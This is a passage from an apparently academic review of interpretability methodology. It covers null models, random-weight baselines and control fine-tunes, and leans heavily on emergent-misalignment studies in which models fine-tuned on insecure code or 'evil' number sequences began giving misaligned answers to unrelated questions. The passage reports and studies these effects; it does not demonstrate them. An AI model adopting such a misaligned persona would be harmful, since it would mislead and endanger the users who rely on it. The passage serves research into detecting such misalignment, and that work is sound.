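### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Steering, ablation and swaps all establish relevance. A direction that makes answers warmer might represent concern for the patient, informal language, or short sentences addressed to "you". Similarly, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even if a label correctly predicts when a feature will be active on new text, it has not been tested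 as a description of what the feature causes.

To test a direction's role, researchers have to find cases where the candidate labels imply different results. If the direction represents short sentences addressed to "you", adding it should change the style of a recipe as much as the style of a reply to a patient. If it represents concern, adding it should change a reply to a frightened patient more than a reply to one who wants to move an appointment.

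*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how a label can fail such a test. Its steering directions had a large average effect on which of two answers the models chose (about 4.9 on a standardised scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length). When the researchers reversed how the answers were encoded, the average effect fell to zero. A direction that represented only the meaning of the answer should have worked under either encoding.

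In a positive example, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the internal record of the current state and left the written text unchanged. If the edited direction stored the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards a particular answer. They could predict the answer exactly because the task had a known rule. Warmth towards patients has no such rule, so the medical team would have to support its label by ruling out rival descriptions one by one.

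## Null models and the controls each claim needs

In many of the checks in the earlier sections, researchers run their whole analysis on something that can't contain the effect they are looking for, and see whether the effect appears anyway. A system used this way is called a null model, and the best-known example in brain imaging was a dead fish.

### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They looked for voxels with a higher signal during the photographs than at rest, using a standard threshold (p below 0.001, in groups of at least three voxels). Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's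 brain cavity. About 8 of 8,064 voxels would pass that p-value threshold by chance, and such false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. Two standard corrections for multiple testing removed all 16, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

Many researchers skipped such corrections. Bennett and colleagues later checked the fMRI articles that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 and found that 74% of them used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

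The dead salmon was persuasive because the analysis was ordinary and only the subject was unusual, so readers could see that something was wrong without knowing which step was faulty. But a null model exposes only the errors that can occur in it. The salmon does not help detect faulty reverse inference, because a living brain does respond to photographs and the dispute is about what that response means.

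### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. Its usual null model is a network with the same architecture and random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers run the same analysis on the real network and on $B$ random ones, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T$ is a score such as the accuracy of a probe. If the real network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B + 1$ networks. Suppose three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the real one. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01, and it can't go any lower without more random networks.

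The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks. One used probes to judge from BERT's activations whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activation, so a probe can learn that "dreadful" goes with negative reviews even though the network has never learned what the word means. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a test with more sentences might have detected it.

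When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information. Much of it comes from the words themselves (for example, "the" is always an article) and remains after random layers process them. The comparison therefore measures what BERT's processing adds to the information already in the words.

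The last experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (an R² near 0.45). Random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but most of the geography that a probe finds there was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would instead have tested whether the network as a whole had learned any geography.

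### Random features with good labels

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for feature labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores came close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the network couldn't tell when a token was repeated.

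Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. But a feature active only on the word "doctor" is easy to label correctly, so a high label score doesn't distinguish it from a feature for something more abstract. The gap between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They conclude that label scores are useful but insufficient, and want researchers to report random baselines routinely.

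*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a trained language model but freezes part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The resulting features were about as easy to interpret as those of a fully trained autoencoder. One of them represented "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which is worryingly similar to the medical team's "bedside manner".

### Why random weights are too weak a null for fine-tuning

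Suppose a probe detects frightened patients with 90% accuracy in the fine-tuned medical model and with at most 75% in any of 100 random networks, giving a p-value below 0.01. If the probe also reaches 90% in the base model, there is no sign that fine-tuning contributed anything. The comparison with random networks shows that training mattered, but nearly all of the training happened before fine-tuning. The base model would beat random networks on most measures of this kind, so a fine-tuned model beating them is not evidence that fine-tuning changed it.

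Random directions inside a trained model have the same weakness. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, then extracted the few directions in which the activations differed most. The directions from four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. The same procedure applied to writing style gave an overlap about 1,000 times the random level, so a large overlap relative to random directions is not strong evidence for a shared "persona" representation. Nadaf therefore relies on a different comparison, in which about 82% of the shared persona representation lay outside the one for style.

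Nadaf also measured how directly the first step of training on various texts pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code scored 0.019, thousands of times the score of a random change to the weights (about 0.000003). But ordinary chat scored higher, at 0.023, and insecure code with the link between requests and answers broken scored higher still, at 0.032. A small difference remained between identical code in two settings. On 69% of 75 test prompts, insecure code pushed harder when nothing in the request justified it than when the request presented it as teaching material.

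### What each null model holds fixed

A better null model shares everything with the fine-tuned model except the thing the claim is about. Since claims differ, so do the null models:

| Null model | What it keeps the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and text | The words and the architecture alone |
| Base model on the same text | Architecture, text and pretraining | The choice of text |
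| Tool refitted to an unchanged model | Model, text and fitting recipe | Retraining of the tool |
| Fine-tune on shuffled labels or rewards | Base model, recipe, inputs and the set of labels | Mere exposure to the material |
| Control fine-tune on matched data | Base model, recipe and all but one ingredient of the data | Fine-tuning of this general kind |
| Same fine-tune with another seed | Everything but chance | Variation from run to run |

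Shuffling needs no new data. The medical team could pair each patient's question with the answer to someone else's, which keeps the vocabulary and length of the answers but removes any connection to what the patient asked. In reinforcement learning, the team could shuffle the rewards among the answers, and *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes a run of that kind. But a shuffled dataset also teaches the model to ignore the question. Nadaf's scrambled code pushed harder towards misalignment than the real insecure code did, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline.

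Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds shows how much runs on the same data differ. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare one base model with one fine-tuned model. It instead compares the changes from fine-tuning with the variation between runs.

### The emergent misalignment controls

Research on emergent misalignment shows how control fine-tunes narrow down a cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Comparing only these two models would show that fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o, but not which part of the fine-tuning was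 responsible. Training on any code, flawed or not, might have weakened the model's safety training.

Betley and colleagues trained three more models to test why the model trained on insecure code became misaligned. One learned from secure code written for the same 6,000 requests, which tests whether training on code is enough. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in response to users who asked for it, for example to teach a security class, which tests whether the flawed code is enough. A third learned to comply with harmful requests, which tests whether a general loss of refusals is enough. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. Betley and colleagues infer that the misalignment depends on the intent the training data imply, because code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious author while the same code in a lesson does not. The inference is reasonable, but the controls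 establish only that the request matters, not whether or how the model represents intent.

The researchers used the same design for a dataset of number sequences. A model instructed to be evil wrote the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666. Models trained on them became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions resembled the training format. Control models, trained on sequences that GPT-4o wrote with no instructions or with instructions to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment, so training on number sequences does not by itself explain the effect.

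Controls also show when a change begins to depend on the factor under study. Betley and colleagues trained an open Qwen coding model on secure and on insecure code, with five random seeds for each, and tested the models every ten steps. The probabilities that the models gave to misaligned choices shifted rapidly at first in both groups, and the groups separated only after about 40 steps. A team that compared only the base model and the insecure-code model at step 30 would have attributed the shift to the security flaws, even though secure code produced it as well.

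A control can account for a large share of a change. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. More than half of the 54-point rise therefore occurred even without security flaws in the training code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated the same answer fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

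A control result from one measurement doesn't carry over to another. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings fell from 30% to 27% after training on secure code but rose to 60% after training on insecure code, so the control accounted for none of the rise. Training can also damage the control model. In one Qwen model, coherence on open questions fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after training on secure code and to 51 after training on insecure code. Subtracting such a control removes the effects of severe disruption, which may not resemble the effects of ordinary training on code.

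The results of the controls also differ between models. In Nadaf's Qwen model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the versions trained on the same code as teaching material. If anything, this reverses the order that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. It doesn't refute their result, because the rates are low and they found that emergent misalignment is much rarer in weaker models. But a team that studies a new model has to train new controls rather than rely on the published ones.

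The same design works for features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, and also varied the proportion of incorrect answers in a dataset of fixed size. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, but misalignment appeared only at some proportion between 25% and 75%. A graded series is better evidence than a single pair of runs, because chance variation in one run is unlikely to produce a steady trend. The feature may be an early warning of misalignment, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or it may simply rise in many models that never become misaligned.

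A matched control removes only the changes that occur equally in both runs. Harmful and good answers may also differ in length or structure, which could explain why some of the many features in Vetter and colleagues' ranking are unrelated to alignment. Other unrelated features may be noise, and training a second pair of models would show which features reappear.

### How many control runs

By the formula above, the smallest p-value possible with one run on the data of interest and $B$ control runs is $1/(B+1)$. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 control runs, and with exactly 19, the run of interest has to outscore all of them. This limit applies to an auditor who receives a single finished model, since that model is the only run of interest.

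A team that can repeat its own training can reach p = 0.05 with six runs instead of 20 by comparing three medical runs with three control runs. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are labeled medical, so p is 1/20 if every medical run scores higher than every control run. This design also shows how much the medical runs vary among themselves. Either design tests only one feature, which the team has to choose from an earlier run.

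### From claim to controls

The table below lists the minimum controls for each kind of claim. The less demanding controls only require running existing models, while the more demanding ones require further training of the measuring tool or the model.

| Claim | Cheap controls | Costly controls |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is new | Both models on many kinds of text; a check for weak or differently timed use in the base model; steering the base model | Refitting the tool to an unchanged model, or training it on two identical ones |
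| A feature became more active | Both models on the same fresh text, with one fixed dictionary; unrelated features, in case all activations grew | None |
| Training on this ingredient taught X | The controls for "became more active" | Control fine-tunes matched in all but the ingredient; at least three runs of each kind |
| X drives the behaviour | Swapping or removing X while the model answers normally; equally disruptive changes to rival directions; a check that other abilities survive | None |
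| A method finds hidden changes | A simple baseline, such as comparing the models' answers; testers who don't know the planted behaviour | New model organisms made in several ways; control fine-tunes with nothing planted |

The claim that a feature became more active is the easiest to defend. Defending it requires running the base model once over the dialogues, a step the medical team skipped to save a few minutes. For most audits, this claim is enough to justify a closer look.

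Showing that a feature is new after fine-tuning is much harder than the number of such claims in the literature suggests. Barez and colleagues describe stage-wise diffing as a way to attribute features to fine-tuning, but the false positives in Bricken and colleagues' pretrained baseline show that the method isn't enough by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about crosscoders using a synthetic control.

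A comparison with random directions helps test the claim that X drives the behaviour, but it isn't enough. In Nadaf's main experiment, removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other subjects. The comparison doesn't test for this, because removing random directions left both the learning and its spread intact.

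Controls also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Removing just one of the components leaves the output correct. A researcher could explain the network by A alone, by B alone or by both, and all three accounts reproduce its behaviour perfectly, so no null model would reject any of them. A further intervention separates them. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the account based on B alone predicts 0. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which intervention will do this.

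To measure how often a method finds changes that aren't there, researchers need the harder version of the identical-models test by Kassem and colleagues, in which one model has been briefly fine-tuned on ordinary text. Readers would learn more from the rate of false discoveries than from another success on a model with a planted behaviour.

### Objections to requiring controls

The most common objection to null models is that they take too much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many need no new training. Researchers can rotate the activations at random, reset one block of the network or shuffle a probe's labels, and 20 repetitions are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. This answers the objection for the probing studies the paper discusses, but none of these shortcuts can replace a control fine-tune. Many research groups could manage six short runs on a few thousand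 examples, but not a repeat of a commercial model's entire later training. A developer that can't repeat the training can still report that a feature became more active between two versions and leave open which part of the training was responsible. It could also test the part it suspects on a smaller model, as long as it presents the result as a finding about the smaller model.

Others worry that strict requirements would stifle exploration. The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because that work is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. This seems right, and it matches the weak form of reverse inference that Calzavarini and Cevolani defend. A researcher who notices that "bedside manner" has risen should be free to say so without six training runs. But researchers can later restate an exploratory finding as a claim that the model "learned" something, without collecting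 any new data. Controls that take little work also help exploration, because a lead that disappears after running the base model on the same text isn't worth a week of steering experiments.

A claim that a tool is useful needs a baseline as much as any other claim does, even on the more radical view that only usefulness matters and not whether the tool's features are real. Someone who uses a feature to filter training data doesn't have to prove that its label is correct if the filter works, but still has to compare the filter with alternatives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a filter that removed the half of a mixed dataset closest to a model's toxic features, which cut the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. A filter that relied on a language model's judgement did comparably well, so the result is weak evidence that the features were needed. Kempf and colleagues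 reached a similar conclusion about using autoencoders to describe behavioural differences.

The strongest objection is that a control can share the change and so hide it. Suppose the medical team's control is a model trained on telephone company conversations, and the "bedside manner" feature rises by 0.06 in both models. The difference between them is zero, so a careless reader would conclude that training had no effect on the feature, even though both models changed and patients will talk to one of them. An auditor therefore needs the comparison with the base model, while the control is useful to someone who wants to know the cause. Similarly, the jump in extreme ratings from 19% to 48% after training on secure code is a real side effect for anyone who uses that model.

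The remedy is to publish the readings for the base model, the control and the model of interest side by side, instead of only a difference or a verdict. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that brain images show results below the significance threshold faintly instead of hiding them.

Even three readings can't reveal a cause shared by the control and the model of interest. Vetter and colleagues used good and harmful advice that Claude had written, so anything the models learned from its phrasing would largely cancel in the subtraction. Yet the phrasing may be part of the cause. When they fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, chosen because they activated the misalignment features, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did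 change the models' behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found this only by varying something that their original control had held fixed.
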